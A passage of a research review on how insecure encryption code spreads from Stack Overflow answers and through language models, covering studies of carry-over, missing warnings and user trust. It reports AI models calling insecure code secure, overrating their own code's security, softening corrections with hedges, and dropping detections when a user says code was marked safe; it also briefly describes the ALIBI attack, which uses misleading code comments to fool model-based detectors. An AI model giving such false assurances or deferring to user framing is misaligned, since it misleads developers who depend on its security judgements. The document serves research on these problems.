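A match between an app's code and a forum answer also doesn't show who copied from whom, because both may have come from the same tutorial. A 2016 laboratory study by Acar and colleagues is better evidence that the forum itself makes a difference. They found that Stack Overflow was easier to use than the official documentation but more likely to lead to insecure code.

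In *A Qualitative Investigation of Insecure Code Propagation from Online Forums* (2019), Bai, Akgul and Mazurek asked developers why they use the code. They picked out popular Stack Overflow answers with eight kinds of cryptographic flaw, such as ECB or a constant IV, and searched GitHub for projects with closely matching code. They e-mailed the programmers without mentioning security, and 133 filled in a survey and 15 gave an interview.

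Many respondents described sensible precautions, such as reading the code until they understood it, writing tests or looking at the comments. Only 8 of the 104 who gave a usable answer on this point mentioned upvotes. Twenty said they mainly cared whether the code worked, including one who said, "I try them out, if they work, I use them."

Interviewees' accounts of how they work differed from what they had done. Of the 12 who said they had consulted a forum when deciding what code to use, 4 had considered security. One programmer called copying from forums "monkey behavior" and a problem of juniors, but said he had taken his own flawed code from some forum: "Just take, use, and go on."

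Others thought that security was a job for a specialist or an outside service, or that it didn't matter in their project. Sometimes that was reasonable. One interviewee used encryption only to make subscriber IDs for a game-cheating program, and argued that nobody would gain anything by cracking them.

None of the 15 had heard about the flaw before the interview, which suggests that correcting an answer on Stack Overflow doesn't reach the people who have already copied it. After the interview, two fixed the flaw, one deleted the project, one closed his GitHub account and eleven changed nothing. Bai and colleagues had no comparison group of developers who reuse forum code safely, and more than half of the survey's respondents had the same flaw in their code, too few iterations in a key derivation function. The interviews therefore explain some of the developers' motives but don't show how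 common each one is.

### Whether old answers get corrected

Jallow and Bugiel traced 2,370 of the snippets that Fischer and colleagues had labelled in 2016, including 687 insecure ones. By September 2023, users had fixed nine of the insecure ones, or about 1.3%.

Jallow and Bugiel sorted 331 edited posts by what had changed. In 256 of them, users had made cosmetic changes, such as to formatting or a variable name, that left insecure code insecure. In a larger collection of 16,343 snippets from 2018, eight changed from one security label to the other over the next five years. The researchers could not match 41% of the 2016 snippets to a post, and users may have corrected some of those by deleting them. Still, the correction rate would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that insecure snippets are rarely fixed.

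Security comments were much more common than security repairs. Jallow and Bugiel used a program to identify comments about security and found them on 3.1 million posts across the whole site. Only 98,139 of these posts, about 3%, also had an edit that its author described as related to security. This count understates the repairs, because users left more than two thirds of all code edits without a description, but the pattern is consistent with what happened to the cryptographic snippets.

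The researchers suspect that most users lack the specialist knowledge to repair flawed cryptographic code. But other kinds of flawed code often go unrevised too. When the researchers repeated a study of C and C++ code, where the typical flaws are memory-handling errors, they found that 81% of the flawed snippets had never been revised.

Answers can also be outdated from the start. Zhang and colleagues, whose work Bai and colleagues summarise, studied obsolete answers across Stack Overflow and judged that 58.4% were probably obsolete when posted. In cryptography, one example is MD5, a broken hash function. The Flame malware exploited its weakness in 2012, yet Chen and colleagues found that answers recommending MD5 peaked in 2014.

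Jallow and Bugiel found that the share of comments about security had risen steadily over the years. When they repeated a study of Python answers, the share of questions with at least one insecure answer had fallen from 18.1% in the 2018 data to 4.9% in the 2022 data. Among accepted answers, the share fell from 9.8% to 2.2%. Part of this drop may come from a change in the material, since the same selection rules yielded less than half as many snippets the second time. The number of snippets with an insecure cipher fell by 37%, less than the fall in snippets overall.

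New posts about Java encryption have improved more clearly. Firouzi and Ghafari found that ECB had become rarer in recent years and GCM more common, notably since 2018, while CBC's share of posts had hardly changed. They also saw a shift from 128-bit to 256-bit keys. Of the 198 posts that used GCM, only 30 (15%) had a violation, compared with 92% of all posts. Some of that difference must be due to the programmers, because one who has heard of GCM probably knows more about keys as well. Some may be due to the search. The rule for constant IVs names the Java class that programs use for a CBC IV, but a GCM nonce normally goes into a different class, so the search may have missed a few programs with a dangerous fixed nonce.

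Old answers stay on the site when users post better ones. Jallow and Bugiel counted 24,767 answers about Java or Android cryptography that users had added since Fischer and colleagues collected their data, in addition to 28,267 earlier ones. Unless nearly all of the new answers are secure, the number of insecure snippets on the site has grown, even if their share has shrunk.

### A shrinking community

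Users have since almost stopped posting on Stack Overflow. They asked 207,169 questions in March 2014, 109,120 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 969 in September 2026, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives yearly totals of 1.3 million for 2022 and about 109,000 for 2025. Both sets of figures exclude deleted questions, and older questions have had longer to be deleted, so the real fall is probably steeper.

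Language models only partly explain the decline in questions. Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the number of questions peaked long before ChatGPT. A strike by the site's moderators in 2023 also affected the figures, and PPC Land adds that newcomers had complained for years about hostile treatment.

For old encryption answers, it matters more who is left to correct them, and research on this conflicts. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that the most reputable ones were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) reports that a Beijing Normal University team studied seven Stack Exchange communities and found that committed regulars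 barely declined. On the sites where AI answers best, however, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half.

The two teams studied different groups of users, so both may be right about their own. If Ching is right about Stack Overflow, the site is losing the people best placed to spot a missing MAC, though the results on reputation and badges suggest that they often missed it before. If the regulars have stayed, they have fewer new questions to answer and could spend the time on old ones. Jallow and Bugiel think something like this may explain the growing share of security comments. Their data on corrections end in September 2023, before most of the collapse.

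Stack Overflow's senior vice-president for community rejected talk of the site's decline, arguing that people now reach its knowledge in other ways and that the knowledge hasn't disappeared (Slashdot, *Stack Overflow: 'Reports of Our Death are Greatly Exaggerated'*, 2026). The site does still hold roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, and the count of new questions doesn't measure how many people or programs read the old ones. But the flawed encryption answers are part of the same archive, with the votes they collected when the site was busy. A correct answer posted today would have to catch up with their vote counts while far fewer people are asking questions.

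## Insecure code carried from a question into the model's answer

A developer whose encryption code fails can now paste it into ChatGPT instead of posting it on Stack Overflow. Most of the flaws on the forum were already in the questions, so the model receives them with the request for help. To test how often those flaws reappear in the model's answers, Firouzi and Ghafari gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, 100 Java encryption questions from Stack Overflow. Each question had an accepted answer, and each post broke at least one of their 13 security rules.

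### One hundred questions for GPT-3.5

The researchers first sent the question alone. If the answer contained a violation, they asked for a "secure" solution, and if that failed too, they pointed out the faulty line.

| What GPT-3.5 had received by then | Answers free of violations |
|---|---:|
| The question alone | 3 of 100 |
| A request for a "secure" solution | 42 of 100 |
| The faulty line | 68 of 100 |

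Given only the question, GPT-3.5 offered working solutions but mostly kept the insecure code around them, much as the forum's accepted answers did. Adding one word to the request fixed the insecure code in 39 more answers, so GPT-3.5 could write the better code for those questions but hadn't done so when the user only asked for a fix. A developer who doesn't suspect a security problem has no reason to add that word.

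Pointing out the faulty line fixed another 26 answers. This is less useful in practice, because a developer who can identify the faulty line has already done the hard part of the review.

Of the 32 answers that were still faulty, 30 used CBC. GPT-3.5 did not flag CBC as a problem, even when the question described a client and a server. For post 18291987, a question about encryption for a chat application, GPT-3.5 recommended GCM one time and CBC another, and called CBC secure. A second run of the whole test would probably have given somewhat different totals.

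The CBC result also depends on the researchers' rule against any use of CBC. Some of the 30 programs may only have encrypted a local file. If CBC was the only fault in all 30, a reviewer who accepts CBC would put the final total at 98 of 100 instead of 68. The researchers' rule is safer for code whose use is unclear, but it accounts for nearly all of GPT-3.5's remaining errors.

Disagreement about what counts as a flaw doesn't explain GPT-3.5's poor initial results. It gave flawed answers to 97 of the 100 plain questions, and most of the flaws that disappeared later were undisputed. The 97% failure rate doesn't apply to encryption requests in general, because every post in the test contained a violation. But so did 92% of the Java encryption posts that Firouzi and Ghafari searched, so the test was probably representative for developers who pasted in Java encryption code at the time.

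### A key made from a username and a password

One of the researchers' examples, post 3451670, shows how a model can improve part of a program and keep the faults in the rest. In August 2010 a user named Bernie Perez wanted to encrypt text with AES under his own key. His program joined three pieces of text and used the result as the key:

K = salt ‖ username ‖ password

Java stopped with the error "Invalid AES key length: 86 bytes", because an AES key must be 16, 24 or 32 bytes long. Perez asked whether he should pad the key, and whether he needed to set anything for ECB or CBC. His code specified only "AES", so it would have used ECB.

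GPT-3.5 chose GCM, which Perez had not mentioned. It also passed the joined text through SHA-256, which gets rid of the error because the output is always 32 bytes long. The way it made the key was still bad:

- The salt was a constant, and the password was written into the program.
- SHA-256 is a fast hash, not a key derivation function, so it gives little protection to a weak password such as Perez's sample, "Password1".
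- The program joined the fields with nothing to mark where one ended and the next began.

The last fault is easy to miss. Suppose one user is called "bob" and has the password "1secret", and another is called "bob1" and has the password "secret". Both pairs give the same text:

salt ‖ "bob" ‖ "1secret" = salt ‖ "bob1" ‖ "secret"

SHA-256 gives the same output for the same input, so the two users share a key. The practical danger is small, because an attacker trying to create a match needs to know or guess the other user's password anyway. But the username was presumably included to give each user a separate key, and it doesn't guarantee that. Prefixing each field with its length would fix the problem. A search for outdated modes and constant values, like the one Firouzi and Ghafari ran on the forum, would not find this flaw.

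The constant salt, the password and the joined fields were all in Perez's question. He explained in a 2012 comment that his real program used a random salt and that he had simplified the code for the forum. The sample values in his post add up to 40 bytes, not the 86 in his error message. A model that receives only the question lacks this explanation, and a developer who copies the model's answer gets a placeholder that looks like a recommendation.

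The hash was not in the question, but it resembles the accepted answer, which originally told Perez to apply SHA-1, an older hash, and keep the first 16 bytes. GPT-3.5 may have learned this from Stack Overflow. The resemblance is weak evidence for that, though, because hashing is also the obvious way to turn text of any length into a key of fixed length, and other programs use it too.

The page shows why a better answer doesn't always displace a worse one. The user who wrote the accepted answer later added a new version above the old one, with a random salt and PBKDF2 at 1,000 iterations, though it still uses ECB. In 2020 a reader reported that the new version stops with the error "Wrong algorithm: AES or Rijndael required". PBKDF2 returns a key with the wrong algorithm name for Java's AES cipher, and the program never converts it. The older, insecure version doesn't have this problem. Another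 user's answer on the same page repeats the older version's hashing lines, including the comment "use only first 128 bit".

### Carry-over and memorised answers

The prompt contained the constant salt, so GPT-3.5 could return it without drawing on a memorised forum page. Firouzi and Ghafari's test is therefore good evidence of carry-over, but it doesn't show that GPT-3.5 had memorised insecure forum answers.

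The study neither shows nor rules out that the model carried flaws over from the code in the questions. To distinguish these flaws from others, the researchers would have had to send each question in at least three versions: with the flawed code, with the same code made secure, and with no code. Flaws that appear only in the version with flawed code are carried over from it. Flaws that also appear when there is no code must come from training or from the task, as when the user asks for an outdated cipher by name.

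*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) described something like carry-over in Codex, OpenAI's early model for writing code. Codex wrote more bugs when the prompt contained subtly buggy code, even when told to write correct code. The paper concludes that Codex was capable of better because it made fewer mistakes after good code. A model trained to predict the next piece of text learns that careless code tends to be followed by more careless code.

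A model can also fail to react to a bug. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four models on completing unfinished programs that contained small, deliberately planted bugs. On one set of tasks, the bugs reduced the share of correct programs from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%. In 90% of the cases examined, the models' usual completions were the same with the bug as without it. These were ordinary bugs that made the program give wrong results, and the models were tiny by today's standards, but the same behaviour would explain an answer that fixes a decryption error and leaves the constant IV unchanged.

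Sometimes the model keeps insecure code because of the user's instructions. Someone who asks for help with a key length hasn't asked for a new file format, and switching from ECB to GCM would make existing data unreadable until somebody converted it. If another program already uses the old mode, the model has to keep it, as a person answering on the forum would.

### ChatGPT's code beside the forum's answers

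If GPT-3.5 mostly repeated what it found in questions, its code might be no safer than the forum's own answers. *Just another copy and paste?* (Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams, 2024) compared the two on the same questions.

Hamer and colleagues started with the 1,429 answers about Java security that Chen and colleagues had labelled, and retrieved 1,377 of them with their questions. They searched for flaws with CodeQL, which needs code that compiles, and only 216 of the 3,739 pieces of Java code in the answers did. They then sent GPT-3.5 the full text of each question and asked for a compilable Java program. This left 108 pairs, from 87 questions, in which both the forum's code and GPT-3.5's code compiled. The pairs cover less than 3% of the original Java code and leave out the short fragments that make up much of the forum.

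Using CodeQL, Hamer and colleagues found 248 vulnerabilities in GPT-3.5's code and 302 in the forum's. GPT-3.5 therefore had 18% fewer, which they report as 20%. (Their conclusion mistakenly states that ChatGPT produced more.) The difference is statistically significant if every vulnerability counts as a separate observation (p = 0.02). But some snippets had many vulnerabilities, including one from the forum with 24, and the difference was no longer significant when they compared the snippets pair by pair (p = 0.25). GPT-3.5 also had slightly more snippets with at least one vulnerability, 87 against 83. The study gives little reason to think that either source was safer overall.

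Much of what CodeQL found was cryptographic:

| Type of flaw | GPT-3.5 | Stack Overflow |
|---|---:|---:|
| Risky cipher or weak hash | 95 | 122 |
| Hard-coded password or key | 36 | 20 |
| Faulty certificate check | 13 | 12 |
| Predictable IV | 7 | 8 |
| Encryption too weak | 4 | 7 |
| Misused random number generator | 0 | 16 |

Only the differences in hard-coded secrets and random numbers were statistically significant. The remaining vulnerabilities included ordinary programming faults, such as files the program never closes (37 in GPT-3.5's code and 29 in the forum's) and infinite loops (8 in GPT-3.5's code and none in the forum's).

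Hamer and colleagues also measured how far the two sources shared their flaws. The overlap was 79% when they checked only whether each snippet had any flaw. With 87 and 83 flawed snippets out of 108, chance alone would give an overlap of about 65%, so the 79% is not strong evidence of a common origin. The overlap fell to 25% when they checked whether the two snippets had the same kind of flaw. Their totals imply that 67 of GPT-3.5's 158 distinct flaws, or 42%, were also in the matching forum code.

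The 67 shared flaws may not have come from the forum's answers. If a user asks how to compute an MD5 hash in Java, the person answering and the model will both use MD5. A flaw may also have been in the question's code, which both were given. Hamer and colleagues did not record what the questions contained, so their data can't show whether a shared flaw came from the question's code, the model's training or the task itself. GPT-3.5 did not get the other 91 flaws by reproducing the answer it was compared with.

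The most similar recent comparison, *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (Rashidi, 2026), covers 117 Stack Overflow answers and 411 programs from nine open-weight models. Rashidi gave the models a short description of each task instead of the forum's question, so the prompts contained no flawed code to carry over. A check for hard-coded secrets matched 36% of the models' programs for the relevant tasks and none of the forum's. The models always used a proper key derivation function for stored passwords, compared with one of six forum answers (17%).

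The studies by Rashidi and by Hamer and colleagues used different models and methods, but both found that models hard-coded secrets more often than people on the forum did. Insecure code carried over from the question can't explain Rashidi's figure. A likelier reason is that both studies asked for complete programs, which need some value for the key, while a person who posts a fragment can leave the key out.

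### Carry-over in newer models

Firouzi and Ghafari tested GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated their test with a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest later studies differ in important ways. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* uses insecure questions from Stack Overflow but evaluates the models' warnings. Manolov and colleagues test cryptographic code with insecure, neutral and secure wordings of the same task, but their insecure wordings request the flaw, such as a hard-coded secret "for simplicity", rather than including it in pasted code.

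The best current evidence on the mechanism comes from coding agents, which are language models that read and edit a software project's files by themselves. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) kept the task the same and changed only the security of the surrounding code. This kind of comparison is missing for forum questions.

In one experiment, the agents completed a missing piece of code in large C and C++ projects. The experiment used 20 pairs of project versions, with similar code elsewhere in the project secure in one version and insecure in the other. Each pair had a known memory flaw that the agent could introduce. The researchers built each finished program and ran it on an input known to trigger the flaw.

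In one task, from the smart card software OpenSC, the agent had to add a two-byte identifier to the end of a file path. If the program doesn't check that the two bytes fit, it can write past the end of the space reserved for the path. Another file in the project did almost the same job. GPT-5.6 Sol read that file in both versions, but included the check only in the version where that file had it.

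When the surrounding code was insecure, the share of secure programs fell for all five models, by 25 to 49 percentage points and by 35.4 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. The models tested included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the problem still existed in the autumn of 2026.

Part of this gap comes from the benefit of a good example. The C and C++ experiment can't show how large that part is, because it has no version without similar code. In Sun and colleagues' other experiment, three agents were asked to write 96 server programs, either alone or next to other finished programs that the task didn't require them to read. Insecure neighbouring programs lowered the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Flaws that had no bearing on the new program made little consistent difference. Poor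 protection of credentials, which includes storing passwords as plain text or with a weak hash, was among the flaws that spread most.

Sun and colleagues asked three of the models whether the flawed C and C++ programs they had just written contained any bugs. The models identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average, so ignorance doesn't explain most of these failures. When asked why they had written the code that way, their explanations cited similar insecure code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. Models' explanations of their own output aren't always reliable, but these agree with the experiment. GPT-3.5 had also written insecure code that it could correct, fixing 39 answers when asked for a "secure" solution.

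Models have become better at finding and repairing flaws on request. In *Secure Coding with AI* (2025), GPT-4o detected about 56% of the flaws in a set of source files and fixed 53% in October 2024, while GPT-4.1 detected 82% and fixed 75% a year later. The models in Rashidi's study repaired insecure code in 77% of attempts. When they failed, they often removed the insecure pattern without adding the correct defence. In encryption code, such a repair might only replace ECB with CBC. This progress helps developers who ask for a review, but Sun and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't stop models from carrying insecure code from a question into their answer when nobody asks them to check it.

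*SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI coding tools, reports contrary evidence from an experiment. The researchers showed six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, 200 short C and C++ functions, each in a vulnerable and a patched version, and asked for new code based on them. The vulnerable version increased the number of reproduced flaws by only 1.0% to 5.5%, which was not statistically significant.

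This result is weaker than it looks. On average, 47.8 flaws per model appeared only after the vulnerable version and 31.2 only after the patched one, which suggests some carry-over. The researchers' statistical test treated the two groups as unrelated, although both contained the same functions, which makes a modest effect harder to detect. They also detected flaws by prompting a language model, whereas Sun and colleagues ran attacks on the finished programs. The experiment is still a reason to doubt that every insecure example has a large effect. In Sun and colleagues' own server tasks, where the agents could ignore the neighbouring code, the effect was small.

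Context can also affect a model's choice of cryptography even when it contains no code. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) examines the notes that chatbots keep about a user between conversations. In one example, ChatGPT used the hash function SHA-256 by default but switched to the broken SHA-1 when its notes contained an insecure preference. A user could therefore get an insecure answer without pasting anything insecure into the current conversation.

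A forum question is more like Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tasks than their server tasks, because the model has to work on the flawed code itself. That suggests models still often carry insecure encryption code into their answers when developers paste it in. But textbooks and documentation have warned against ECB for years, so a current model may correct it more readily than a missing length check in a smart-card driver. CBC without a MAC is the harder case, since the code looks sound and GPT-3.5 left it in place even after the researchers asked for security.

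## Missing warnings and unfounded assurances

When a model keeps a user's insecure code, its answer often contains no warning about the problem. One Stack Overflow user was fetching a list of web addresses with Python and asked why "%0A" appeared at the end of each one. The line that fetched them set "verify=False", which turns off the check of a website's certificate. Without that check, someone on the network can pose as the website and read or change the data.

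GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all explained the stray characters correctly and suggested a function that removes them, but none mentioned the certificate check. The user would have had a working program and no reason to look at that setting again.

### How often models warn

The example comes from *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, in which Sajadi, Le and colleagues gave the three models 300 Stack Overflow questions containing vulnerable code. They started with Python and JavaScript questions that had an accepted answer and did not mention security. CodeQL, the tool Hamer and colleagues used, flagged the code in 4,935 of them, and from these the researchers chose two sets of 150.

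In one set, forum users had posted an answer or comment pointing out a security problem. In the other, nobody had mentioned security, and the researchers rewrote the code to make the models less likely to recognise it. Three researchers then read all 900 model answers and recorded which warned about the flaw.

| Questions | Llama 3 | Claude 3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forum users had pointed out the flaw | 42 of 150 (28%) | 33 of 150 (22%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
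| Nobody had, and the code was rewritten | 19 of 150 (13%) | 18 of 150 (12%) | 25 of 150 (17%) |

Asking a second model would not have helped much. The researchers' figures on overlap imply that all three models gave no warning on 79 questions in the first set and 116 in the second.

The models warned about hard-coded keys and passwords in only 24 of 81 answers (30%), though these were among the flaws they caught most often. The list of commonly caught flaws doesn't include cipher modes or IVs. The models probably warn about CBC without a MAC less often than about a hard-coded key, because the flaw is something missing from the code.

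Sajadi and colleagues also looked at 3,794 ChatGPT conversations shared publicly by October 2023. They found 102 technical conversations that discussed security, and ChatGPT raised the subject first in 69 of them. But only 24 of those mentions included any detail about the user's program. Many were closer to "always keep the user's privacy and security in mind", which would not have helped the programmer with the disabled certificate check.

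### Did the models learn the warnings from the forum?

On average, the models warned about the flaw in 30% of answers when forum users had pointed it out and in 14% when no one had. One explanation, which Sajadi and colleagues lean towards, is that the threads were in the models' training data. If a user had commented that the code was open to attack, a model may have learned to connect that code with the warning.

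The rewriting could also have lowered the rate by itself. The researchers used a program that renamed variables to labels such as "VAR_0", rearranged loops and inserted code that does nothing. If a program writes a variable called "password" to a log file, the name shows that the data is sensitive, and renaming the variable "VAR_0" removes that clue. The models warned about sensitive data in log files in 32 of 87 answers in the first set and in only 1 of 18 in the second.

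The gap in warning rates between the two sets almost disappeared for hard-coded keys. The models warned in 18 of 60 answers (30%) in the first set and 6 of 21 (29%) in the second. The rewriting may have hidden some flaws more than others, since a hard-coded key still looks like a constant after someone renames the variable. However, the second set had only seven questions involving hard-coded keys.

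The two sets also contained different flaws. People may have overlooked those in the second set because they were harder to see, or ignored them because they did little harm. Some may have been false alarms from CodeQL, although the researchers chose the tool because it raises relatively few. Models could fail to mention the same flaws for the same reasons, even if their training data included none of the threads.

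Questions posted after a model's training ended would make a cleaner test. The model could not have read those threads, so if it still warned more often about flaws that forum users had noticed, the more likely reason would be that those flaws are easier to spot. The researchers could also have given the models each question in both its original and rewritten forms.

Research on ordinary programming questions gives some support to the training explanation. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, checked GPT-3.5's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions and found errors in 52%. The share was 47% for questions from before ChatGPT's release and 58% for later ones. They think GPT-3.5 had seen more about the older topics. Newer questions may also be harder, since the easy ones already have answers on the site.

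Learning from the threads is therefore plausible, but the 16-point gap doesn't measure how much the models learned there.

### What the warnings contained

When the models did warn about a flaw, their warnings included more explanation than those from forum users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 gave the cause of the flaw in 95% of their warnings and Claude 3 in 91%, compared with 82% for forum users. The models' warnings also more often described a fix or a possible attack.

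One question contained JavaScript that ran text from the page's address as code. A forum user commented, "You have a pretty nasty XSS vulnerability here", meaning that an attacker could run hostile code in a visitor's browser. GPT-4 explained how an attacker could exploit the code and showed a safer way to write it, which makes its warning better for a beginner.

For the first set, the researchers selected only questions on which a forum user had posted a warning. GPT-4 gave a warning for 40% of them.

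A detailed explanation can also be wrong. In an example from *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), a model correctly reported that a program used memory after releasing it, but identified the wrong lines as the cause. A developer who followed that explanation could change those lines and leave the real fault in place.

### What a forum page shows and a model's answer leaves out

The 2011 page whose accepted answer encrypts a Java string with DES also shows the date, the votes, the critical comments and the later secure answer. If a model gave the same DES code, its user would normally see only the code and an explanation, with no sign that the advice was old or that anyone had objected to it.

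The date may be the most useful of these for encryption. A reader who sees 1,000 iterations in an answer from 2011 has a reason to check whether the number is still adequate. Losing the votes and the accepted mark does little harm, since Chen and colleagues found that they barely separated secure answers from insecure ones.

Comments can warn readers about problems in an answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, found that users had updated only 20.5% of the answers identified as obsolete. They advise readers to go through the whole thread, including the comments, because the answer itself may not have been corrected. But most of the 32 near-identical answers that disabled certificate checks had no warning anywhere, so a careful reader of those pages would have been no better off than a model's user.

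Competing answers help even a reader who can't judge between them. If one person recommends CBC and another recommends GCM, a beginner at least learns that the choice matters. A model could describe the disagreement too, but a user who asks for working code usually gets one recommendation.

Stack Overflow users also wrote more tentatively than GPT-3.5 in 2,000 pairs of answers that Kabir and colleagues compared using word lists. GPT-3.5's answers scored 13% higher for confident, influential language, contained 10% fewer tentative words and discussed risks less. People wrote things like "I guess", while GPT-3.5 produced phrases such as "this will certainly fix it". Counting words is a crude method, and words that express certainty were not significantly more common in GPT-3.5's answers. Newer models may also write differently. Still, readers can tell from "I guess" that the advice is one stranger's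 opinion, and GPT-3.5's more formal style lacks that cue.

A cryptographer who finds a mistake on a public forum years later can warn the next reader, but a conversation with a model is normally private, so nobody who knows about MACs is likely to see it. The user can ask the model a follow-up question and get a reply within seconds, which is an advantage over an old forum thread, but she has to think of the question. In the 69 shared conversations where ChatGPT brought up security first, only 14 users took the subject further. A model that searches the web can also link to its sources, and a user who opens the link can see the original date and comments.

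### Calling insecure code secure

Sajadi and colleagues measured how often models failed to warn about flawed code, so their results don't show how often models call such code safe. GPT-3.5 gave a false assurance when it recommended CBC for a chat application and described it as secure. Larger measurements of false assurances mostly cover other kinds of security questions.

*Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* (Chen, Arunasalam and Celik, 2023) tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard on more than a hundred popular misconceptions. The models wrongly supported them 21.3% of the time on average, and 32.6% when the questions were repeated or reworded. In *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained* (2024), Llama repeatedly and wrongly claimed that Google's password manager uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing why. Both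 tests involved questions from the general public, and the models are old.

A more recent paper, *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026), asked models to estimate how likely their own code was to be secure and tested whether these estimates were calibrated. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the programs it rates 80% likely to be secure are secure.

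They gave three models 100 Python tasks, each designed to elicit a particular flaw, and collected 12,000 programs per model. In a separate request, they asked the model to estimate the probability that its program was secure. The first column below is calculated from the paper's figures for actual security and average overconfidence.

| Model | Average estimate | Actually secure | Insecure but rated at least 80% likely to be secure |
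|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | about 60% | 12–15% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | about 40% | 16–17% | 18% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | about 47% | 5–7% | 38% |

These figures almost certainly exaggerate the problem. Siddiq and colleagues counted a program as secure only if it also passed functional tests, but they told the models to assume that it worked. A program that crashed without exposing any data therefore counted as insecure, even if the model was right about its security. Another table in the same paper gives only about 17%, 10% and 9% for the last column.

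Under the same scoring rule, the share of insecure code with a high rating rose to between 70% and 83% on tasks from real software projects, where the model had to repair a known vulnerability. The study is good evidence that these models were overconfident, but weak evidence of how overconfident they were. The models also gave these ratings because the researchers asked for them, and might not express the same confidence in an ordinary answer.

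### Agreeing with what the user says

A developer may paste in a program and mention that a scanner has already approved it, or that it came from a popular answer. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested how this kind of remark affects eight models. They kept the code the same and added a sentence saying that an automated security analysis had marked it "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE".

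Some models detected far fewer vulnerable functions when told that a scanner had marked the code "SAFE". In a set of 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected about 12 percentage points fewer than with a neutral request, and Qwen3 Coder about 18 points fewer. GPT 5.2's detection rate hardly changed with the "SAFE" label, but it fell by 9 points when the model was told that the code had been marked "VULNERABLE".

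A model could reasonably use an earlier result as evidence, so a change in its verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. But across the experiments, when a remark made a model flag more of the vulnerable functions, the number of corrected versions it flagged rose by nearly as much. The remarks changed how readily the models flagged code, but did little to help them tell vulnerable functions from corrected ones.

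The reputation of the code's author had a similar effect on several open-weight models. When Shahriar and colleagues attributed the code to a principal security engineer, the detection rate fell by 7 to 17 points in four of them. Claude's rate changed little overall, and GPT 5.2 found slightly more flaws.

Telling a model "This is the accepted answer and it has 900 votes" could plausibly work in the same way, but nobody appears to have tested it. The code flaws in the experiment were also mostly unlike encryption mistakes. The "SAFE" and "VULNERABLE" labels made less difference for flaws with a recognisable pattern (12.6 points) than for those that require reasoning about what the program does (19.7 points). ECB has an obvious pattern, so a model may recognise it whatever the user says. Whether a program needs a MAC depends on how the data will be used, so a reassuring remark is more likely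 to sway the model there.

Comments inside the code can also contain reassurances, and the evidence conflicts on whether these mislead models. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes an attack called ALIBI, which used comments with invented safety claims to get flawed code past model-based detectors. The same paper cites Thornton, who tested misleading comments on 100 samples and found no significant effect on the leading models.

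Sometimes a user states a false belief outright, such as "AES-CBC is secure, so I don't need a MAC, right?" A model can correct her and still leave her with the wrong impression. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often obscure their corrections with agreeable phrases and hedges, in all five languages tested. An answer might praise AES for three paragraphs and then suggest that she "may also want to consider" a MAC. She might still skip the MAC, even if every sentence in the answer is true. The paper covers false statements in general, so the rate for encryption is unknown.

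### Whether users believe the answers

In the best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues asked 47 people, mostly students, to solve several security-related programming problems, including an encryption task. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on Codex and 14 could not, but everyone could search the web.

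One task was to write two Python functions, one to encrypt and one to decrypt a string with a given key. A correct and secure solution came from 21% of the people with the assistant (about seven of 33), compared with 43% of those without it (about six of 14). The group with the assistant was also more likely to use trivial ciphers, such as replacing each letter with another.

One participant got code from the assistant that used AES in EAX mode, which, like GCM, produces an authentication tag. The function returned the ciphertext but not the tag. The participant assumed the tag wasn't needed and submitted the code. EAX was a suitable mode, but without the tag, a receiver couldn't detect tampering.

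*False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the term "false security confidence" for the belief that insecure code is secure because it works. Perry and colleagues found signs of misplaced confidence on all five tasks they analysed, with participants who had an AI assistant rating their answers as more secure, on average, than those without one did. One participant remarked, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

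On the encryption task, people who wrote insecure code with the assistant rated their code's security 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for people who wrote insecure code without the assistant. The difference is large, but the 2.0 average is based on only the two people whose code was categorized as "insecure", or about six people if it also includes partially secure answers.

The evidence about the code itself is also weak. After adjusting for experience and training, Perry and colleagues found p = 0.018 for the assistant's effect on the encryption task, above their corrected significance threshold of 0.01. For all five tasks together, p was 0.056. The experiment suggests that the assistant did harm, but the study was small, and Codex was far weaker than today's models.

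A larger and more recent experiment, by contrast, found no sign that using Google's Gemini made code less secure. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, hired 159 freelance developers to build part of a website with user accounts. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Gemini and a third used the paid version. Among the 138 who submitted working programs, the average security score out of 5 was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid version. The differences were not statistically significant.
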